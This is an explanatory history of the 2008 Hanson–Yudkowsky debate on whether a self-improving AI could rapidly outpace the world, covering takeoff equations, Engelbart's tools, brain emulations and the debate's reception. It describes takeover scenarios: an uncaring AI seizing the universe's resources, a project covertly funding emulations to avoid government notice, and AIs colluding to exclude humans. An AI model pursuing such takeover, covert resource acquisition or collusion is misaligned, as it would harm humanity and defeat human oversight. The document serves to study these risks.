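random tries. Before life began, the universe had only luck to work with. A long-lived star did nothing to make the next star last longer.

The first molecule that copied itself changed this. Yudkowsky supposed that such a molecule had one chance in 10^30 of forming and then made 10 billion copies, which would make the pattern 10 billion times easier to find. But he thought the copying errors mattered much more. Some faulty copies were better at copying themselves, and some of their faulty copies were better still, so for the first time a search could build on its successes.

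Yudkowsky thought the quality of the search mattered far more than the amount of material in it. Replacing several tons of early replicators with a few dozen modern cells would have drastically reduced the total mass of life but moved evolution ahead by billions of years. So Hanson's figures for population and output did not impress him much.

### Evolution, brains and culture

Yudkowsky then asked how the design process itself had changed over time. Natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new organ, and for most of its history it worked the same way: organisms mutated, reproduced, and survived or died. Sex was a rare change to this process because it added the mixing of genes.

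Animal brains added little at first. A beaver can build a dam but can't work out how to build a hive, and whatever it learns is lost when it dies. Human brains could design almost anything, and language let people build on what others had learned. A programmer can now design something with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Writing and science sped up progress again but left the brain as it was, so discovering Bayes's theorem did not turn its first discoverer into a perfect Bayesian.

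So in each period something fixed, first natural selection and then the human brain, did the designing while its products changed. An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would have no such fixed part. Yudkowsky thought this would be the biggest break since the first replicator.

Hanson tested this against the historical record, reasoning that if changes to the process of design matter most, they should coincide with the largest speed-ups. He took a list of five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago, and thought that perhaps two of them had changed the process of design. He also saw no sign that the arrival of humans had raised growth rates much more than farming or industry had.

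Yudkowsky replied that the number of organisms is a poor measure of design. A new kind of wolf that was 20 per cent better at hunting but needed 10 per cent more energy would replace the old kind, even though the land could then support fewer wolves. He also denied that other innovations had to be small. Hanson accepted that changes to the design process may be larger than most, but said many other things affect how much an innovation matters. The wolf example is fair, but it left Yudkowsky without a measure of his own that anyone could check against the record.

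He made the same case more vividly in a dialogue between two observers who have seen evolution but never a human civilisation. The sceptic thinks it absurd that brains could beat natural selection by much. The believer guesses that, a billion years from now, brains may design a machine with a thousand parts in only ten years, which is still far too cautious. The dialogue illustrates how a sensible-sounding forecast can fail badly, though people who predict wonders that never arrive could tell the same story.

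### Cascades, cycles and insight

Progress can also jump without any change in how fast the designer works. On 24 November Yudkowsky described three ways this can happen.

In a *cascade*, one development makes the next one easier. Yudkowsky's example was human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA and separated only a few million years ago. He guessed that our ancestors became better at modelling one another, which helped them to model themselves and so made language possible. Language then led to politics, and being quick-witted became a greater advantage. Evolution kept searching at its usual pace, but our ancestors "fell up the stairs". He admitted that nobody could tell from the fossils what had happened in what order.

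In a *cycle*, the output of a process goes back in as its input. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Let k be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. In the first successful run k was 1.0006. Suppose 1,000 neutrons start the reaction. After 10,000 rounds there would be about

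1,000 × 1.0006^10,000 ≈ 403,000

neutrons, but if k had been 0.9994 there would be only two or three. A tiny difference in the pile makes an enormous difference in the result. For an AI, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky noted that the comparison is inexact, because an AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to keep finding new ones.

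An *insight* is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Yudkowsky imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to things, and later to add six to odd numbers. They might never evolve general addition, because their special cases cover nearly everything they meet. A person who understands addition can add any numbers. He thought programmers with an insight into intelligence could suddenly get ahead of those without it, and that an AI would speed up sharply once it could do AI theory itself.

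Hanson did not deny that such things happen. But he thought that sets of tools that improve one another usually run out of easy gains quickly, and that at most three such bursts of improvement in human history had been large enough to change the world's growth rate. He replied that very broad insights are rare.

### When an AI works on itself

Yudkowsky's next source of sudden jumps was recursion. When a capable AI writes a chess program, it uses its knowledge and ways of thinking without changing them. But if it finds a better method of storing and retrieving memories, it can use that method in its own code and become better at solving the next problem.

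The British statistician I. J. Good had proposed the underlying idea in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky in 2001, but applies it much more broadly, even to cases where humans still do almost all the work. In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted a narrow meaning, and complained that people kept telling him humanity was already improving itself, even though inventing farming is very different from rewriting a brain.

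He did not think every program that works on itself will take off. An optimising compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster. If it makes itself 20 per cent faster, it might use the time it saves to find a few more improvements, but the total would be only about

20% × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + …) = 20% / (1 − 0.2) = 25%.

Here k is 0.2, and the gains soon stop.

A more interesting example was Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It used rules of thumb to design things such as fleets for the war game *Traveller*, and some of its rules could modify other rules and themselves. Eurisko became *Traveller* champion without having played a human before. But it eventually stopped finding ways to improve itself, even with Lenat helping to remove bad rules. Yudkowsky thought it wasn't intelligent enough to find enough good changes. That is plausible, but the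 best example of a self-improving AI he knew of had still stalled, and his case for a takeoff depended on machines that nobody had built.

Hanson asked why computers in general did not count as recursive, since engineers use them to design better computers. Yudkowsky answered that they help with too little of the work. If someone expects a word processor to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimates tenfold how much effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain is 2 per cent, because writers still have to think of the ideas.

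Hanson's best reply was that being able to change your own design doesn't mean you know how to change it well. In a 2010 post he compared minds to cities, which work because people have got thousands of details right. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce a city that suddenly outdoes all the others, and he thought minds would improve in the same gradual way.

### A simple equation for takeoff

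Yudkowsky explained feedback with money. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he imagines a friend who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. After a century of rolling the bond over, the friend has received $50,000 in interest. Someone who could reinvest every payment at the same rate would have

$10,000 × 1.05^100 ≈ $1.3 million.

The spender's total depends only on time, y = f(t), while the investor's total grows at a rate that depends on its current size, dy/dt = f(y). Yudkowsky made this general point about AI but did not propose a particular curve. He warned that nobody could really describe a self-improving AI by solving such equations.

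A simple version still helps to show what the argument depends on. Let I be the AI's capability, and suppose that

dI/dt = c × I^a.

The number c sets the pace, and a determines how strongly present capability speeds up further gains. Let I start at 1 and let c be 0.1 a year, so that every case begins with growth of 10 per cent a year. The solutions for three values of a are

- a = 1/2: I = (1 + 0.05t)²
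- a = 1: I = e^(0.1t)
- a = 2: I = 1 / (1 − 0.1t)

| a | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time until I = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | 180 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 46 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | 9.9 years |

When a is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When a is 1, growth is exponential. When a is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that capability becomes infinite after a finite time, in this case ten years. Real capability can't become infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

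Yudkowsky thought an AI working on itself would either stall or explode. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a later Less Wrong summary of his view, says the process should either "flatline, or FOOM", and that progress at a human pace is extremely unlikely. The equation gives this only limited support, because growth neither stops nor explodes for any a between 0 and 1, which is a wide range. Yudkowsky could answer that an AI's knowledge, methods and hardware would all feed into one another, so the total effect would be stronger than one equation suggests.

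The pace of growth matters as much as the shape of the curve. If c were 0.1 a *day*, capability would reach 100 in 180 days even with a at 1/2, fast enough to surprise most governments. Yudkowsky had reasons to expect a high c. Computer chips perform billions of steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. An AI might also rent a huge number of computers, or break into poorly secured ones online. Our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, and he asked readers to compare that with an AI that gets 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

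The equation leaves out delays for running experiments or building factories. It uses a constant, whereas Yudkowsky expected some stretches to be easy and others hard. It also treats capability as a single number, and Hanson doubted that one measure of "smarts" could summarise the abilities of very different AIs.

Nobody in 2008 had a good estimate of a, and people have since tried to get one from data on AI research. Yudkowsky relied on evidence from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as you would expect for a primate of our size, and he saw no sign that evolution had slowed down on the way to it. If each step towards human intelligence had been exponentially harder than the one before, progress under steady selection pressure should have slowed drastically. But he also thought that sexual selection may have put extra pressure on our ancestors' brains, in which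 case the pressure was not steady, and he admitted that intelligent designers might face diminishing returns where evolution had not. Hanson expected diminishing returns because he thought people would find the easy improvements to minds first, and he had learned from his own years in AI that the rest would be very hard.

### Why the gains would stay in one project

An explosive rise in ability could still benefit everyone if it spread. Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that Engelbart's team could never have taken over the world with better computer tools. A firm that produces 1 per cent of the progress it uses, and gets the rest from outsiders, gains only half a per cent overall when its own research becomes 50 per cent faster. Yudkowsky thought an AI that did the outsiders' work itself would escape this limit.

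Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI project could buy what it needed. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that programs learned slowly because they knew so little, so he started Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge. Hanson found this convincing because he too thought knowledge, which projects can buy, mattered more than design.

Yudkowsky thought Cyc held almost no real knowledge. He suggested replacing every English word in an AI with a random string of letters and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would play just as well, whereas Cyc could perhaps still count. He compared this to training a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", which wouldn't teach it anything about France. He thought bought content was useless to an AI without the right architecture, and that an AI with it could learn for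 itself. Hanson answered that random strings would also ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation, and that builders of better architectures could translate Cyc's contents and use them.

Yudkowsky argued that AI projects would find little to trade because their designs would differ. Two carmakers can copy each other's engines, but two AIs might represent knowledge so differently that an improvement to one's memory would be useless to the other. He pointed out that AI researchers already shared very little of what their programs had learned. Hanson kept asking why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to the others, as discoveries do among people.

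Finally, a small lead could grow. Yudkowsky imagined a race to emulate human brains in a world that already has very powerful computers. One team has emulated researchers working a day before its rivals do, and they run at 10,000 times human speed. In an hour they do more than a year's thinking and make themselves ten times faster. In the next hour they do 11 years' worth. He did not expect this particular future, and noted that if emulations arrived while computers were still slow, a day's lead would hardly matter.

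The equation shows when he would be right. Suppose two projects are identical except that one started six months earlier. If a is 1, the leader stays about 5 per cent ahead, and if a is 1/2, its percentage lead shrinks towards zero. If a is 2, the follower is at about 17 when the leader reaches 100, and only about 20 when the leader reaches 1,000. So Yudkowsky needed either a above 1 or a takeoff too fast for rivals to respond, and in both cases the leader had to keep its secrets.

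Yudkowsky thought competitors in molecular nanotechnology could probably stay level by sharing their work. With AI, he expected that one more discovery could let a project take over, even if it had shared all its earlier work. Hanson replied that anyone who said this of AI, but of no earlier technology, needed "a damn good additional argument".

### What this meant for safety

If one AI pulls far ahead, its goals determine what happens to everyone else. Yudkowsky illustrated this with invented numbers. In his example, an AI that does not care about people values sharing its technology and trading at 10 and taking over the universe at 1,000, so it will take over. It does not need to hate humans to do this, because it can use the matter in our bodies and our planet for something else.

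So he thought the builders had to get the AI's goals right before it became powerful. He did not object to concentrated power as such. Bostrom had used the word *singleton* for a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as an AI or a democratic world government. Yudkowsky thought some possible AIs would never harm people or tell them how to live, even if they had the power to. He was more afraid of a future without a singleton, in which rival powers would waste vast resources on defence and nobody could stop a sadist from torturing captive minds.

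Hanson agreed that *if* all this were true, and nobody could prevent other people's attempts, the only reasonable plan was to build a friendly AI first. But he warned that a project that announced this plan could provoke a serious conflict, especially if taking over the world proved harder than its members expected. He also asked whether the builders could slow an AI down as it approached human level and examine its goals.

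### The weak inside view

A disagreement about method lay behind these disputes, and Yudkowsky discussed it on 18 November. He thought a detailed inside view works when people understand every part of a problem precisely, as with the path of a rocket to the Moon, and that the outside view works better for familiar kinds of project that usually run late. For something really new, he recommended a *weak inside view*, which means thinking about the causes at work and drawing only rough conclusions where the evidence is very one-sided. Using this method, he could say that faster minds should speed up progress, but not what the new doubling time would be.

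Yudkowsky accused Hanson of relying on surface likeness, by which he meant projecting a trend past a change in its cause. You can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because you know what it does to nerves and muscles. Only the second method works for a creature nobody has poisoned before. He thought that calling human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" came close to assuming what Hanson was trying to prove.

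Hanson answered that everyone has to ignore some details, and which ones you can ignore depends on your purpose. A hammer's colour doesn't affect how hard it hits, but it matters if you want to hang the hammer on a wall. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the concepts Hanson used to study growth, while Yudkowsky's were mostly his own. Hanson hoped that if Yudkowsky could not connect his concepts to the historical record, he could connect them to other data.

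Yudkowsky replied that he needed less evidence because he asked only easy questions. That is a good defence of the claim that machines able to improve themselves would speed up progress. It is much weaker for his timescale of "weeks or hours", or for the claim that one project would get nearly all the gains, because both depend on quantities he said he could not estimate with his method.

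## What happened when the two sides met in 2008 and 2011?

The argument on Overcoming Bias had two rounds, a short one in June 2008 and a much longer one that began on 12 November and continued through the next month. The book that collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's exchange has 55 posts: 27 by Hanson, 25 by Yudkowsky, two by Carl Shulman and one by the economist James Miller. Some of the most useful replies were in the comments, where the two men answered each other within hours.

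### June 2008

On 23 June Yudkowsky replied to Hanson's forecast based on past growth modes. He was busy with other things and called his post a "down payment" on his views. Hanson answered the same day, noting that their estimates might not conflict, since neither had claimed that a full AI would be the next big innovation. He also noted that Yudkowsky had not yet said who would gain, which turned out to be the main question.

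Hanson tested Yudkowsky's ideas against the fossil record, and Yudkowsky protested that Hanson had read too much into them. Hanson then asked why anyone should worry that the next change to the design process would cause a speed-up if the earlier changes had not.

Yudkowsky gave a proper answer five months later, on 21 November. He wrote that such changes are rare because evolution cannot plan ahead. A new way of evolving has to help the creatures that carry it within a generation or two, or it dies out, however much it would have sped up evolution later. So most of history shows what happens *without* recursion, and he asked readers to imagine adding it. The record therefore offers little evidence of how large the effect would be.

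In the meantime the two had met at a conference in Oxford, where Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth rates. Yudkowsky was surprised, because he had never thought of trying.

### The case of Douglas Engelbart

Hanson opened the main exchange on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, and sometimes the tools in a set can be used to improve one another. UberTool plans to improve such a set repeatedly, keeping the results to itself, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers what would convince them, if they were venture capitalists, that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

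The next day Hanson offered a real case. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking, and he then led a skilled team that did this for years. In 1968 they showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century early and in detail, and his team used its own tools to make better ones. Hanson asked what chance of taking over the world it would have been reasonable to give this team.

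Hanson gave his own answer on 15 November in "Friendly Teams". Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Their tools do not seem to have made them radically productive, even at improving their tools. Hanson doubted that time-traveling to see modern software would have helped them much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He then asked why we should worry about a small team of AI minds, or a single one, if nobody needed to worry whether Engelbart's team was friendly.

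Yudkowsky's first reaction was "What on Earth? With a *mouse?*" After reading the beginning of the 1962 paper, he found the comparison more sensible, since Engelbart had been trying to make people cleverer. In his reply of 26 November, he argued that Engelbart had overestimated how much of thinking consists of handling words and symbols, which a computer can help with, and underestimated the work the brain does outside our awareness. He also argued that Engelbart had wrongly assumed users would be as able as Engelbart himself. His counterexample was the Windows Vista shutdown menu, on which 43 people at Microsoft spent more than a year, producing a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu.

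Hanson had asked whether Yudkowsky really thought modern computers made an office worker only 10 per cent more productive than one with the tools of the 1950s, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that the size of the first gain mattered less than whether it led to more gains. Suppose a team's tools make it 50 per cent more productive, and this leads to a further 10 per cent and then 1 per cent. The total is

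1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67.

If the outside world has a thousand times as many people working on computers as the team has, the team still does less than 0.2 per cent as much work. It also has to buy its chips and electricity from other firms and can't improve those itself. Yudkowsky added that computer mice *did* take over the world, but as part of ordinary economic growth.

In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström doubted that this fully answered Hanson. He supposed that writing takes up 2 per cent of research and that an AI's own thinking would take up 90 per cent. If a tool can speed up only a fraction f of the work, the whole job can never go more than

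1 / (1 − f)

times as fast. That is 1.02 times for the word processor and 10 times for the AI. Ten times is a lot, but after that the AI would also be waiting for everything else. Häggström saw that the AI might find ways to improve everything else too, but then he wondered why the same argument would not work for word processors.

Yudkowsky's best answer is that a word processor can't do any of the remaining work, while a sufficiently general AI might do nearly all of it. His argument therefore works only if f gets very close to 1. Engelbart's case doesn't test this. It isn't a very good test of UberTool either, because, as both men acknowledged, Engelbart never set out to take over the world and didn't try to keep his inventions to himself.

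### Waiting for the main argument

On 18 November Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should be working on making it friendly. They disagreed modestly about whether emulations or hand-written AI would come first. They disagreed most about whether one AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1 per cent, while Yudkowsky seemed to put it at 10 per cent or more. Hanson then said it was up to Yudkowsky to make the case.

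Yudkowsky first wanted to check whether he and Hanson disagreed about the past. The next day he posted his account of the origin of life, and Hanson found nothing important in it to dispute. When Yudkowsky said he had thought they might differ on interpretation or emphasis, Hanson replied that after 21 years of marriage he knew better than to pick fights about emphasis.

Hanson eventually summarised Yudkowsky's argument himself, in "AI Go Foom". (The book dates the post 10 November, but in it Hanson quotes his own post of the 18th.) In his version, a machine can rewrite all of itself and a human can't, so the machine's intelligence grows faster, and whatever grows faster eventually wins. Yudkowsky replied in a hurried comment that his argument was about fitting curves to the history of optimisation and then feeding the output back in. He added that Hanson seemed to think he could predict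 what Yudkowsky would say next, and was wrong.

By 21 November Hanson was proposing a pause until Yudkowsky was ready to state his key argument. He said that at talks he waits for the main point and then questions only what matters to it. Yudkowsky preferred to go through the premises in order, because he feared that people who start from the conclusion will look for ways to defend it. The worry was reasonable, but his approach left Hanson answering posts for weeks without knowing which parts mattered. Yudkowsky did not list his positions in one place until 11 December.

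### The guest posts

Hanson posted his scenario for emulations on 22 November, and it drew Shulman and Miller into the debate the same day. Shulman argued that the first project able to run emulated researchers cheaply could use them to get far ahead of everyone else. He also explained how a private project might pay for the computers without attracting a government's attention. Its emulations could write music, games and books to sell online under another company's name, or the project could secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives with access to server farms. Each step is possible, but the blog's own posts on bias had warned readers not to find such detailed stories too convincing.

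In the comments, Yudkowsky summed up Shulman's point as the leader getting its researchers wholesale while everyone else pays retail. Hanson replied that the true cost of using an emulation yourself is what you could have earned by renting it out. He argued that if firms gained much from buying from themselves, they would merge into giant conglomerates, but conglomerates usually do worse than smaller firms. Shulman's own point was that at first only the leader would know how to make cheap emulations, so it would get a far higher return on research than anyone else. Hanson said he could not win a "word war of attrition" with Shulman and asked for a short summary he could answer. Miller then said that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed. Shulman replied that this would work only if lenders could trust contracts and property rights, and if the borrowing did not lead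 a government to seize the project.

Miller's post "Billion Dollar Bots" was about what would happen before emulations were cheap. Someone with $300 million to spend on computing should rent rather than buy, and if they needed only a thousand hours, they could use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware. So the first emulation might appear while it was still very expensive and perhaps ten times slower than a person. Everyone would then expect the price to fall and would know years in advance that emulations would transform the economy. Miller thought governments would spend trillions trying to develop cheap emulations first. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer that everyone slow down, yet each would gain by taking risks whatever the other did. He hoped the United States would be so far ahead that China would not try to compete.

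Hanson objected that Miller, like Shulman and Yudkowsky, was assuming a total war. He had already told Shulman that his comments sounded like "crazy paranoid rants" and asked whether any social scientist found them remotely plausible. Miller, a social scientist, answered "Yes." Miller argued that war is rare today because it doesn't pay, and that this could change. Hanson agreed that war can pay, but saw no good reason to expect it in this scenario.

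On 30 November Miller suggested that Hanson was describing the period after emulations arrive, while Yudkowsky was describing the period starting with an intelligence explosion, or at most a day before it. If the explosion comes long after the first emulations, both could be right. This would remove some of their disagreement about emulations, but Hanson also expected the gains from hand-written AI to spread.

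### What if the other man is right?

Yudkowsky asked Hanson that day for a "line of retreat", meaning what he would do if one project could pull far ahead. Hanson said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight. Yudkowsky did not accept this as a plan. He compared it to the answer of a theist who, asked to imagine that there is no God, says he would go through life trying to ignore the void in his heart. Yudkowsky wanted something practical, such as regulations to slow AI down.

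Hanson then said he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition, given Yudkowsky's assumptions. But he thought telling the world you are building an AI to take it over sounds like a declaration of war. Yudkowsky replied that he was writing a computer program and cooperated with the world every time he went to a supermarket. Hanson was more worried about how other people would react. In his view, a person who steps on an ant may not call it war, but could be in serious trouble if they announce the plan and have badly underestimated the ant.

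### Shared standards and black boxes

By December the argument had narrowed to whether AIs could share what they learned. Yudkowsky had argued that their designs would be too different. Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" on 6 December that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then settle on a few. People once tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. As standards form, those who stick with odd designs tend to fall behind because they can't use everyone else's improvements. So the variety that Yudkowsky saw at AI conferences might only show that the field was young. Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design.

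Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby isn't an example of raw data going into the right design. Hanson said that babies also inherit a lot of information about which patterns to look for, and that parents direct their attention and tell them things. By information he meant any content that helps a mind focus its attention well, rather than plain facts such as the capital of France. Yudkowsky said this was much like his own picture of an AI, except that his would start with less built in. This was probably the closest they came to agreeing on any technical question. The remaining question was how much a new AI would have to absorb from human culture, and Hanson thought it was a great deal.

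On 8 December Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models were full of "little black boxes" that behaved like humans but cost less. He wanted to open the boxes and ask what happens when someone enlarges or redesigns the mind inside. Hanson replied the next day in "Are AIs *Homo Economicus*?" that he found this amusing, because people usually complain that economists' models are not human *enough*. The people in them are often selfish, live forever and make no mistakes, so an economist can't usually tell whether they are humans or AIs. He was willing to add details that mattered, such as AIs being able to copy themselves, run at different speeds, buy and sell parts of their minds, or open their minds for inspection to prove they were honest.

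Yudkowsky said this still left out the main thing, how steeply an AI's abilities would rise as it grew and redesigned itself. Hanson thought trade in mind parts covered this, and that the size of the gain from better parts was "exactly the debate we've been having". He was right that an economic model can include Yudkowsky's claim, but the model needs an estimate of how much a better mind improves the next one, and economists had no data on that.

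They also disagreed about whether selfish creatures can cooperate. Yudkowsky thought human economies depend on an evolved sense of honour, and that AIs with no concern for us could easily agree to cut humans out. Hanson said economists understood well how selfish creatures cooperate through institutions. He expected AIs to leave humans alone because attacking them would endanger the institutions that kept peace among the AIs.

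### Why had they not agreed?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted that honest, rational people who know each other's opinions should rarely keep disagreeing, so their own disagreement was embarrassing. In "True Sources of Disagreement", on 8 December, Yudkowsky tried to find the cause. On a walk the day before, he had asked himself why he believed what he did, and he thought Hanson would have to ask himself the same question.

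Hanson's stated reason for doubting Yudkowsky was that experts had not tested his concepts. Yudkowsky suspected that this was not the whole reason, and compared a model of each man's. His own was about emulated researchers who work on faster computers while running on them. Let y be the logarithm of computing speed. If speed grows exponentially with human researchers, y rises steadily. If the researchers speed up along with the computers,

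dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t),

and speed itself, 1/(C − t), becomes infinite at time C. Yudkowsky meant this to hold only while computers would otherwise have kept improving exponentially. Hanson's model was in his paper "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence". Yudkowsky thought that neither had much support from experience, and that his was simpler.

Hanson answered that thousands of specialists had spent decades testing growth models and were the best judges. He also said that companies such as Intel weigh their researchers' speed against experience and pay. Yudkowsky doubted that experts who had only studied humans could judge models of other minds. They discussed asking a referee, and Hanson proposed his colleague Garrett Jones, who worked on intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky was interested but wanted to know whether Hanson had already talked to Jones about it. Asking a referee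 was sensible, but an economist would have started with Hanson's concepts and an AI theorist with Yudkowsky's.

Two days later, in "The Mechanics of Disagreement", Yudkowsky used a coin to show how a disagreement can survive. Suppose you have evidence that a fair coin landed heads, and it favours heads by 4 to 1. You tell someone that the chance of heads is 80 per cent. They have separate evidence of their own, and after hearing you they say 25 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 3. If they took your evidence at full strength, theirs must favour tails by 12 to 1, because

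4 × 1/12 = 1/3,

and you should move to 25 per cent as well. But perhaps they thought you were overconfident and counted your evidence as only 2 to 1. Then theirs favours tails by just 6 to 1. If you still trust your own 4 to 1, your odds are

4 × 1/6 = 2/3,

or a 40 per cent chance of heads. (The figure in the book is 57 per cent, which doesn't follow from the odds given there.) You now disagree, 40 per cent against 25, about how far to trust *you*.

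Yudkowsky admitted that an argument at this level soon turns into "psychoanalysis and noise". He listed three excuses for continuing to disagree: the other person's arguments are clearly wrong, they clearly haven't taken yours into account, or they clearly trust themselves too much. He warned that creationists use all three against scientists. Hanson added that if you knew your opponent would disagree only when one of these was true of you, you should take the disagreement as a sign that one of them was true and give way.

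Hanson had asked Yudkowsky a similar question on 7 December. If Yudkowsky's views were so far from everyone else's, what did he know that they did not, and why couldn't he tell them? The argument about modesty two years earlier had run into the same problem, because each man would have deferred to a better reasoner but neither could show that he was one.

### What each man conceded

Hanson began to close the discussion with "Wrapping Up" on 7 December, saying it had taken more time than he had. He again granted that Yudkowsky should go ahead with a friendly AI if he was sure of his case. Otherwise, Hanson preferred ordinary liability law. He compared AI to a pit bull, which you may keep if you can pay for the harm it does, and thought AI developers should have to show that they could pay too, perhaps by buying insurance. The insurers would then want tests and would slow development where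 necessary. This could work for accidents that leave someone to pay and someone to collect, but not for the takeover Yudkowsky feared.

Hanson now thought the dispute came down to how much AI's *architecture* matters compared with its *content*, and how quickly people could find better architectures. He imagined twenty deep insights, each of which made an AI twice as effective. Together they would make it

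2^20 ≈ 1 million

times as effective, which he called "nowhere near enough".

He explained why on 10 December, in "What Core Argument?" He rounded the world's population to ten orders of magnitude and reasoned that an AI able to take over the world would need roughly that much more capability than one person. Because the AI would start far below one person, he put the total growth at over twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Its capability would have to double every two and a half hours, far faster than nearly all AI researchers or growth economists expected. He granted that evolution's clumsiness suggests the design of minds could be substantially improved, but he compared this to seeing that a car's bumper is too heavy, which doesn't mean you know how to make a car.

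Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week "doesn't sound right" unless the AI already had nanotechnology. He expected an AI to take some number of years to reach the critical point, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and by more afterward. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, so on Yudkowsky's account the twenty insights that Hanson had dismissed could be enough. The two may not have been measuring quite the same thing, since Hanson was thinking of something like economic output. Still, they had argued for a month before discovering how much they disagreed about the growth a takeover needs.

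Yudkowsky conceded more the next day in "What I Think, If Not Why", a list of his positions without the reasons for them. He thought a takeoff would probably be fast by human standards, but said his core argument would hold whether it took a week or two years. A processor running at 2 billion steps a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^17 in two years, and he saw no reason why an AI's growth should fit a human idea of a short time.

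This makes Yudkowsky's view easier to believe but weakens part of it. Hanson had written on 30 November that he found it hardest to accept a takeoff much shorter than one team's lead over another. Two years is twice the lead Hanson expected in a race to build emulations, so competitors would have time to respond. Yudkowsky's argument would then depend more on secrecy, or on AIs being unable to use one another's improvements.

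He also used the list to correct Hanson's description of his plan as "a God to rule us all". He wanted programmers to have an AI work out what humanity as a whole would want after enough reflection, rather than give it their own values, whether libertarian, socialist or anything else. He thought the best result might be an AI that set up better rules for the world and then faded into the background. But unless somebody solved this problem, he expected the first AI to take off to be unfriendly.

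### Jane Street and the book

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the question again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The Less Wrong wiki's page on the two men describes it as a stand-up debate and links to a video and a transcript. Hanson followed it with a post called "Debating Yudkowsky". He was still unconvinced in 2014, when he wrote "I Still Don't Get Foom".

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, published the posts as a free ebook of about 730 pages. It includes the Jane Street transcript, a technical report on takeoff that Yudkowsky wrote that year, and a 56-page summary by Kaj Sotala. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, had asked Sotala for the summary in spring 2012, and Sotala had a draft by November. Häggström found the summary competent and fair but thought it added very little to the posts.

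Häggström's October 2013 review was very favourable to the book and leaned towards Yudkowsky. He thought Hanson mostly extended past trends while Yudkowsky reasoned from how things work. As a statistician, he was not convinced by a forecast based on so few growth modes. But he was uneasy about Yudkowsky's dialogue in which a sceptic fails to foresee what human brains will do, because it reminded him of cranks who point out that people laughed at Galileo too. He also did not accept that Hanson and Yudkowsky's continued disagreement meant one of them had to be irrational, since nobody has shown which prior a rational person should start with.

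Writing on Econlib (2013), Bryan Caplan agreed with Hanson that *if* superintelligence came, it would come gradually and in many places. But he was surprised that Hanson thought it plausible at all, and his own rule was "I'll believe it when I see it." He argued that clever adults do not keep getting cleverer, even when they spend their lives studying intelligence, and that processes that feed on themselves eventually level off.

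Several of Caplan's readers answered that people can't edit their own brains, whereas an AI might be able to edit its code, and that growth could level off far above the human range. Other readers said that people *do* make themselves cleverer, with better study habits, pencil and paper, or computers. One commenter, Stephen Diamond, noticed that the two groups contradicted each other. He thought Caplan's argument was a good reply to the second group, and that the group's existence showed the argument was less silly than the first group had claimed.

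## What became of the group after 2009, and how far did it shape AI safety?

Hanson and Yudkowsky were already planning to write less when they began their long debate. On 17 November 2008, five days after Hanson's opening post, Yudkowsky explained in *Whither OB* that Hanson would cut back once they finished arguing about AI. Yudkowsky was far behind with other work and would stop posting every day. The two wrote most of the blog, so they had to decide what to do with it.

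Yudkowsky saw three options for Overcoming Bias. He and Hanson could find about seven good authors to write one post a week each, let readers submit posts and vote on them, or close the blog and keep the archive online. Yudkowsky preferred to keep the blog going with fewer posts and start a community site beside it. The blog's most popular post had been by a reader, Kai Chang, about a professor who put one false statement into every lecture. Yudkowsky thought other readers might have stories as good, but neither he nor Hanson had time to vet them all. FHI and the Singularity Institute both offered to pay for software.

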